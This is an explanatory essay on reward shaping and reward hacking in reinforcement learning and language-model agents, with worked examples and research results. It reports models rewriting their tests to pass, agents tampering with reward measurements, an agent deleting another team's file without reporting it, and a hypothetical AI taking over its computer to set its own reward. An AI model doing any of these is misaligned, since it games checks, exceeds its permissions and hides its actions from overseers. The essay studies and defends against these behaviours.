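These methods can improve accuracy even when their rewards change which policy is best. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) compares its agent, InfoReasoner, with Search-R1, an earlier agent trained on final answers. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, InfoReasoner answered 41.4 percent correctly with two search turns and 42.6 percent with four, with no further gain from six or eight. Search-R1 answered 32.4 percent correctly with two turns and levelled off at 34.6 percent by six. The paper attributes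 InfoReasoner's lead partly to avoiding redundant queries, but these accuracy figures don't show how many queries were redundant.

### Credit for steps that pay off later

Even a reward that telescopes can mislead an agent if each step gets credit only for its own gain. Suppose the agent must say whether two hidden coins show the same face, and each search reveals one coin. The reward for a search is the increase in the agent's chance of being right, minus 0.05. The first search leaves that chance at 50 percent, so its reward is −0.05. The second raises it to 100 percent, so its reward is 0.45. An agent that considers only the immediate reward will never start searching. If the first search also receives a fraction g of the second search's reward, its value is −0.05 + 0.45g, which is positive when g exceeds about 0.11.

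In *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) tested this effect in a setting where they could calculate the optimal policy exactly. An agent had to identify a hidden target using tools that differed in cost and reliability. Agents trained on the final outcome behaved most like the optimal policy. Agents rewarded for the immediate gain in certainty, with no credit for later gains, behaved most like a policy with one-query lookahead.

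They then varied g, the credit discount, from 0 to 1. Between g = 0.50 and g = 0.70, the agents switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the optimal planner. On the test cases, the action the reward favored was always optimal once g passed a threshold somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95. At g = 1, the gains telescope, and their expected total differs from the outcome reward only by an amount the agent can't influence.

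Wu and colleagues also trained agents with potential-based shaping that included deliberate errors in the potential. These agents still behaved like the optimal planner, because the errors cancelled over the episode. The researchers then tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with tools described in ordinary language. Rewarding the outcome and rewarding the immediate gain again produced different behaviour, even when the researchers reworded the descriptions. The tasks were small and artificial, with handwritten scoring rules, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that the results extend to learned process reward models.

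### A delta reward that pays for no change

A reward called a "delta" reward doesn't necessarily telescope. In *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about satellite and aerial images. A detector checks the model's first draft for hallucinations, such as a building that isn't in the image, and scores the faithfulness of the draft's reasoning from 0 to 1. If it finds one, the model revises the draft once. A "delta reward" then depends on how much the score changed.

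| Change in faithfulness score | Delta reward |
|---|---|
| Up by 0.4 or more | 1.00 |
| Up by 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Up by less than 0.2 | 0.65 |
| No change | 0.50 |
| Down by less than 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Down by 0.2 or more | 0.00 |

Each attempt receives this reward exactly once, so the 0.50 for no change is a constant and gives the model no reason to stall. If every revision earned the reward, the model could raise its total with revisions that changed nothing. The delta reward has a weight of 20 percent in the total, and a correct answer has a weight of 40 percent. Five revisions that changed nothing would therefore add 0.50 to the total, compared with 0.40 for a correct answer. Even revisions that made the work slightly worse would add to the total.

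Subtracting 0.50 from every entry wouldn't fully solve this. A model could lower its score by 0.5 in one revision, for a penalty of 0.50, then restore it in five revisions of 0.1 each, for a reward of 0.15 each time. It would end with its original score and a net reward of 0.25. The table penalizes one large fall less than it rewards several small rises that add up to the same change, much like the clipped reward for the agent on the slide.

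The reward is also flawed when there is only one revision. A draft with no hallucinations needs no change, so it earns a delta reward of 0.50, while a draft with a hallucination that the model then fixes completely earns 1.00. If everything else is equal, making a mistake and correcting it earns 0.10 more in total than avoiding it. A signed difference is harmless only if the agent can't choose its starting score, and here the model writes the first draft. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that hallucinations remained common in first drafts throughout training, which they attribute to the difficult questions they had selected, though the reward may have contributed.

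The full method still improved average accuracy on four benchmarks by 3.3 to 11.6 points, depending on model size. The experiments removed all the reinforcement learning or all the revision, but never the delta reward alone, so they don't show whether that reward helped.

### A proof of invariance with no shaping

In *HarnessMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) present a correct version of potential-based shaping for language-model agents. They train a controller that decides what an agent should do next, such as retrieving information, checking a result, revising a draft or submitting an answer. The language model doesn't change. They prove the policy invariance theorem for this setting. They also prove that a bonus for a particular action, such as checking, can make unnecessary checks part of the best policy.

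In their experiments, however, they set the potential to zero everywhere, so every shaping reward was zero and the controller learned only from the quality of the finished task. The controller raised the average quality score by 18.2 points on an adapted set of customer-service tasks and by 13.2 points on an adapted set of database tasks. These gains are evidence for training a controller on final results but provide no evidence about potential-based shaping, which the experiments never used.

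## When the score itself can be gamed

A signed difference stops an agent from collecting the same score twice, but it doesn't correct a wrong score. If a faulty sensor in the corridor gives cell 2 a score of 20 and the signed difference is the whole reward, an agent that waits in cell 2 until time runs out receives 20, while one that reaches the goal receives 5. Cell 2 becomes the best place to finish, even though the agent collects the false score only once.

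Adding the difference to a sound task reward makes the faulty sensor harmless, as long as the program sets the score to zero at the end of the episode. Waiting in cell 2 then totals 0 and reaching the goal totals 10. This protection covers only mistakes in the potential. Suppose the sensor works, but the task reward mistakenly gives 12 to an agent in cell 2 when time runs out. Waiting in cell 2 is then the best policy without shaping, and by the invariance theorem it is still the best policy with shaping.

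### The flipped brick

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps of 50 milliseconds, or 7.5 seconds. The standard reward, 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, was sparse because the arm had to reach, grasp and line up the brick before receiving any reward.

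Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was instead rewarded for the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured while the arm wasn't touching the brick. The agent turned the red brick upside down, so that the bottom face was on top, rather than stacking it on the blue one.

A flipped brick scores as well as a stacked one, because its bottom face is also about one brick's height above the table. To compare ways of rewarding this height, suppose the arm can flip the brick by step 40 or stack it by step 100. One brick's height scores 1, and a brick upright on the table or in the gripper scores 0.

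| Reward | Flip by step 40 | Stack by step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Score at every step | 111 | 51 |
| Signed difference alone | 1 | 1 |
| Signed difference, plus 1 for a finished stack | 1 | 2 |
| The same, with the final score set to zero | 0 | 1 |

If the agent receives the score as its reward at every step, flipping the brick earns 60 more than stacking it, because flipping is quicker. A bonus for stacking would have to exceed 60 to make stacking the better choice. If the reward is instead the signed change in score, the agent gains nothing by holding a high score for longer. It also can't profit from repeating the flip, because it loses 1 when it picks the flipped brick up again. But flipping and stacking now earn the same total, and flipping is easier.

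Suppose an attempt to stack succeeds with probability p and otherwise leaves the brick on the table. With the signed difference alone, stacking earns p on average and flipping earns 1, so flipping is the best policy whenever p < 1. Discounting also favours flipping, because its reward comes sooner. At γ = 0.99, a rise of 1 is worth 0.68 on step 40 and 0.37 on step 100.

With an extra reward of 1 for a finished stack, stacking earns 2p on average, so it beats flipping only when it succeeds more than half the time. An agent that is still learning to stack will do better by flipping. If the program also sets the final score to zero, flipping earns nothing, so stacking is better however rarely it succeeds. The last row is proper potential-based shaping, and it works here because the reward for a finished stack is correct. If the program recognised a finished stack by the height of the bottom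 face, flipping would earn that reward too.

Krakovna and colleagues suggest describing the goal more fully, by requiring that the red brick's top face be above its bottom face and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue brick. A flipped brick would then score nothing under any of the four rewards. They warn that such a condition is easy to leave out, and that leaving one out matters more as learning algorithms improve, because a weaker algorithm might never find the unintended solution.

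### Models that rewrite their tests

A coding task shows how a faulty task reward can spoil training. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on programming problems from LeetCode. A program earned 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. In one version, the models could also change the code that ran the tests, although no prompt told them to.

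Wu and Tang measured how often the trained models rewrote the tests when they were allowed to, and how often they solved the problems when they weren't allowed to rewrite the tests. The table shows both rates in percent.

| Model | Permission during training | Rewrote the tests | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9 | 6.8 |
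| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9 | 1.9 |

The models trained with permission had become worse at programming. After the same training, two newer models also rewrote the tests, Qwen3-4B 79.0 percent of the time and Qwen3-8B 75.2 percent.

Potential-based shaping would not have changed which behaviour received the most reward. If a model solves 15.2 percent of the problems and its programs always compile, its average reward for honest work is 0.5 + 3 × 0.152, or about 0.96. Successfully rewriting the tests gives 3.5. Adding a potential that estimates how promising an unfinished program is would lower both averages by the potential of the prompt, so rewriting the tests would still give 2.54 more.

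Shaping might still affect how soon a model starts to cheat. In about the first ten training steps, the models often tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts earned little reward. They then turned to solving the problems honestly, but after about step 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, this time successfully. Wu and Tang suspected that honest attempts had earned reward too rarely, and they tested this in two ways.

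When the models were given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to rewriting the tests. Lowering the limit on how many correct solutions could count towards each training update, from 50 to 10 out of 256 attempts, made both models return to cheating sooner. A potential that helped a model find correct solutions early might therefore delay the cheating, but the model would have to solve every problem to earn as much reward as one that cheats every time.

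Wu and Tang call the experiment a stress test and don't claim that production systems give models this kind of access. They note that restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than the training methods they propose.

### A formal definition of hackability

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the full definition behind the earlier test for a hackable reward. It makes the limits of shaping precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

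J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Two rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the return under one reward while decreasing it under the other. Otherwise, they are unhackable. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at 1. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher score for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot must choose a fixed list of rooms. It gives no credit for the kitchen, but it never scores one list above another that the owner values more.

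That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well. The reward for the attic and bedroom gives the first robot 1 and the second an average of 0.5, but the owner values the first robot's work at 1 and the second's at an average of 1.5.

The main theorem generalises this. Among all stationary policies (those whose action probabilities depend only on the current state), two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. A reward that leaves something out or adds something irrelevant is therefore hackable if this changes the ranking of any two policies.

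The proof is short if a policy may also toss a coin at the start to choose between two policies, then follow the chosen one throughout. Suppose two rewards are unhackable, so they agree on a best policy and a worst one. Take some other policy whose return is 30 percent of the way from worst to best under the first reward and 70 percent of the way under the second. A coin toss between the best and worst policies has an expected return 50 percent of the way under both. That is higher than the other policy's return under the first reward and lower under the second, so the rewards are hackable, which contradicts the assumption. Unhackable rewards must therefore place every policy at the same percentage, which means that they rank all policies alike.

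Skalse and colleagues needed a longer proof for stationary policies. They also showed that considering only nearly optimal policies, or only almost deterministic ones, doesn't help. With a finite set of policies, such as the robot's fixed lists of rooms, there is always a non-trivial reward that is unhackable but not equivalent.

Potential-based shaping meets the strict condition. By the invariance proof, it lowers every policy's return by the same amount, so the shaped reward is equivalent to the task reward.

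Potential-based shaping preserves the task reward's ranking of policies, so it neither corrects errors in that ranking nor adds new ones. Let R be the task reward, F the shaping term, and R* the reward that would capture what the designer wants. R + F ranks two policies the wrong way round compared with R* exactly when R does.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict. A single misranked pair of policies makes a reward hackable, even if no learning algorithm would ever find them. An agent therefore won't necessarily exploit a hackable reward.

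### Tampered measurements

An agent can also get a false high score by interfering with the measurement. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was trained to grasp an object using human ratings. Instead, the hand hovered between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. In more serious cases, called reward tampering, the agent alters the sensor, the program or the people that the reward depends on. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

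Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, trained agents in several small worlds where the agents could tamper with their observed reward. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent pushes objects into a goal area. The true reward per step is +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, but the agent can press a switch that makes each rock appear to give +10.

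Suppose the agent has time to deliver one object, which then stays in the goal area for 50 steps. The table compares the usual reward with the signed change in the goal area's score.

| Behaviour | Reward at every step | Signed difference |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver a diamond | 50 | 1 |
| Deliver a rock | −50 | −1 |
| Press the switch and deliver a rock | 500 | 10 |
| The same, with a penalty of 20 for the switch | 480 | −10 |

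The signed difference reduces the gain from tampering to a fiftieth, but it reduces the honest reward just as much, so pressing the switch still earns ten times as much as delivering a diamond. The reduction matters only relative to something that doesn't shrink, such as the penalty in the last row. A penalty of 20 makes little difference when tampering earns 500 but more than cancels the gain when it earns 10.

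Another of their tasks shows that a one-time bonus can be enough to draw an agent away from its real task. They added a hidden button to Reacher, a simulated arm that is supposed to move its tip to a target. The arm earned a one-time bonus of 50 after spending 15 consecutive frames in a small region. Agents trained with a standard algorithm learned to collect the bonus and did worse at reaching the target.

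If the tampered score serves only as a potential, and the task reward is sound, the agent gains nothing from tampering over the whole episode. The false rise adds 10 when the agent presses the switch, and the final step subtracts it. This cancellation works only if the agent can't tamper with the calculation. Krakovna and colleagues mention the extreme case of an AI system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. It could do this at every step, after the program has done the subtraction, so nothing would cancel the gain. An agent that could keep lowering the stored old score would also create a new false rise each time.

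Opryshko and colleagues propose a defence that filters the agent's experience instead of changing the reward. When an unexpected reward arrives, the method briefly trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without it. It then compares the copies using the agent's current estimates of what is rewarding, and discards the experience if learning from it leads to a worse policy by those estimates. An agent that has learned to value diamonds would therefore not learn from the reward for pressing the switch and moving rocks.

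In four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, agents with this defence did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. If the estimates are never wrong by more than ε, the method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε.

However, the estimates have to come from experience without tampering. In the robot tasks, this experience came from random movements, which rarely triggered the loophole. In the grid worlds, the researchers built safe copies with the loophole removed, which a designer can do only after finding the loophole. Most of the tests also compared the copies using the environment's true rules, which an agent outside a simulation wouldn't have.

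### Damage before the baseline

If the reward is the signed change in score, an agent gains nothing by damaging something and then repairing it, because the repair only earns back the reward lost to the damage. The agent does gain if the program records the starting score after the damage, because then only the repair is counted.

Suppose a robot looks after a house with three rooms. The score is the number of clean rooms, and each day's reward is the evening score minus the morning score. All three rooms are clean one evening. During the night, when nothing measures the score, the robot dirties two of them. The score starts at 1 in the morning and is back to 3 by evening, so the robot's reward for the day is 2, when it would have been 0 if the robot had left the rooms alone.

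Only delta-based rewards have this loophole. If the robot were rewarded at every step for the number of clean rooms, it would do best by keeping all three clean all day, and dirtying them overnight would reduce its reward until it had cleaned them again. A reward for the number of clean rooms in the evening would also give it no reason to make a mess.

One fix is to use each evening's score as the next day's starting score. The differences then telescope across days as well as within them, so the overnight damage cancels the morning's gains. More generally, the program should record the baseline before the agent can influence it. The models that revised their own first drafts about satellite images had a similar opportunity to influence their baseline.

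A fixed baseline doesn't penalise damage that the agent repairs in time. If the robot locks the family out of the kitchen for an hour and then unlocks it, the signed differences add up to zero. If the hour matters, the designer has to add a separate penalty, for example for each minute that the door is locked.

### Counting unexpected changes

*StateForge* (Fei, Xin and colleagues, 2026), a training method for language-model agents that use software tools, combines a fixed baseline with a broader score. The paper gives the example of an agent that has to update Alice's address in a database. The agent might update Bob's address instead, even though every tool call succeeds. Or it might update both addresses and get full marks on a checklist that covers only Alice's.

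Their reward compares the state of the database at the end with its state at the very beginning:

R_goal = matched / (required + U)

Here "required" is the number of changes the task calls for, and "matched" is the number of those the agent made correctly. U is a penalty for changes the task didn't call for. An unexpected change to a single value adds 1 to U, and an unexpected new or deleted record adds the number of values in it. The reward is 1 only if the agent made every required change and no others.

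In one worked example, a task requires two changes. An agent that makes one of them and adds an unrelated record with two values earns 1/(2 + 2), or 0.25. In the address example, updating only Alice's address earns 1, updating both addresses earns 0.5, and updating only Bob's earns 0.

An agent can't improve its score by damaging the database and then repairing it, because the baseline is always the original state. Some of the demonstrations that Fei and colleagues used to prepare the models include deliberate disruptions, such as overwriting an update the agent had already made. The agent has to repair these disruptions but earns no extra credit for doing so, since the baseline doesn't change.

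Fei and colleagues built 544 simulated environments and 1,697 tasks, with an average of 69 tool calls per task. They first trained two models on demonstrations and then used reinforcement learning, with R_goal as 90 percent of the reward and correct formatting as the other 10 percent. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from 85.3 to 91.2 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 90.6 to 91.7 percent for one with 9 billion. They didn't train a model without the penalty U, so the results don't show how much it contributed.

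The formula also leaves some gaps. The score never falls below zero, so an agent that has made none of the required changes loses nothing by making a hundred unwanted ones. An agent that makes both required changes and 98 unwanted ones scores 0.02, still more than it would score by doing nothing. The program also counts a changed list as one change, so emptying a mailing list of a thousand names is penalized the same as removing one name.

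Comparing only the first and last states can also miss part of the task. In one example from Fei and colleagues, the agent must remove a hotel's Wi-Fi listing and then restore it. If the restored listing is identical to the old one, an agent that skips both steps ends in the same state as one that completes them. Fei and colleagues plan to add constraints on what happens along the way. They also point out that the reward is only as reliable as the task description and covers only effects that the simulated environment represents. For example, an email to the wrong person would not lower the reward if the environment had no record of sent mail.

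### Checking outcomes independently

A better score leaves an agent fewer ways to score well without doing the task, but a designer can rarely be sure of having found them all. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from data are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then testing the policy before anyone relies on it.

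The evaluation has to use a measure that the agent couldn't influence during training. In Wu and Tang's experiment, the training reward rose as the models learned to rewrite the tests. The researchers found the damage by running the models' programs against tests that the models couldn't change.

Wu and Tang also tried checking each attempt during training. In one method, Claude Haiku 4.5, another language model, judged whether each attempt exploited the tests, and the program penalised the attempts it flagged. Phi-4-mini then rewrote the tests 31.6 percent of the time instead of 99.9 percent. Their own method reduced the reward when Phi-4-mini's internal activity resembled a pattern associated with taking shortcuts, which lowered the rate to 24.9 percent. The model then solved 12.0 percent of the problems, still fewer than the 15.2 percent it solved after training without permission to change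 the tests.

Independent tests of finished models show that cheating is still common in some of them. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The table gives the results for seven of the 20 models.

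| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1 percent of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so small differences between models mean little. The tracker measures behaviour after training, so it can't show which kinds of reward produced the cheating.

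A signed difference would fail in one of the scenarios, where the agent had to free up space in a file store that several teams shared. According to Faisal, one agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A reward for the change in free space would credit the agent with all 9,100 megabytes, just as if nobody needed the file. A penalty for unexpected changes would catch the deletion only if the task specified which files the agent was allowed to remove.
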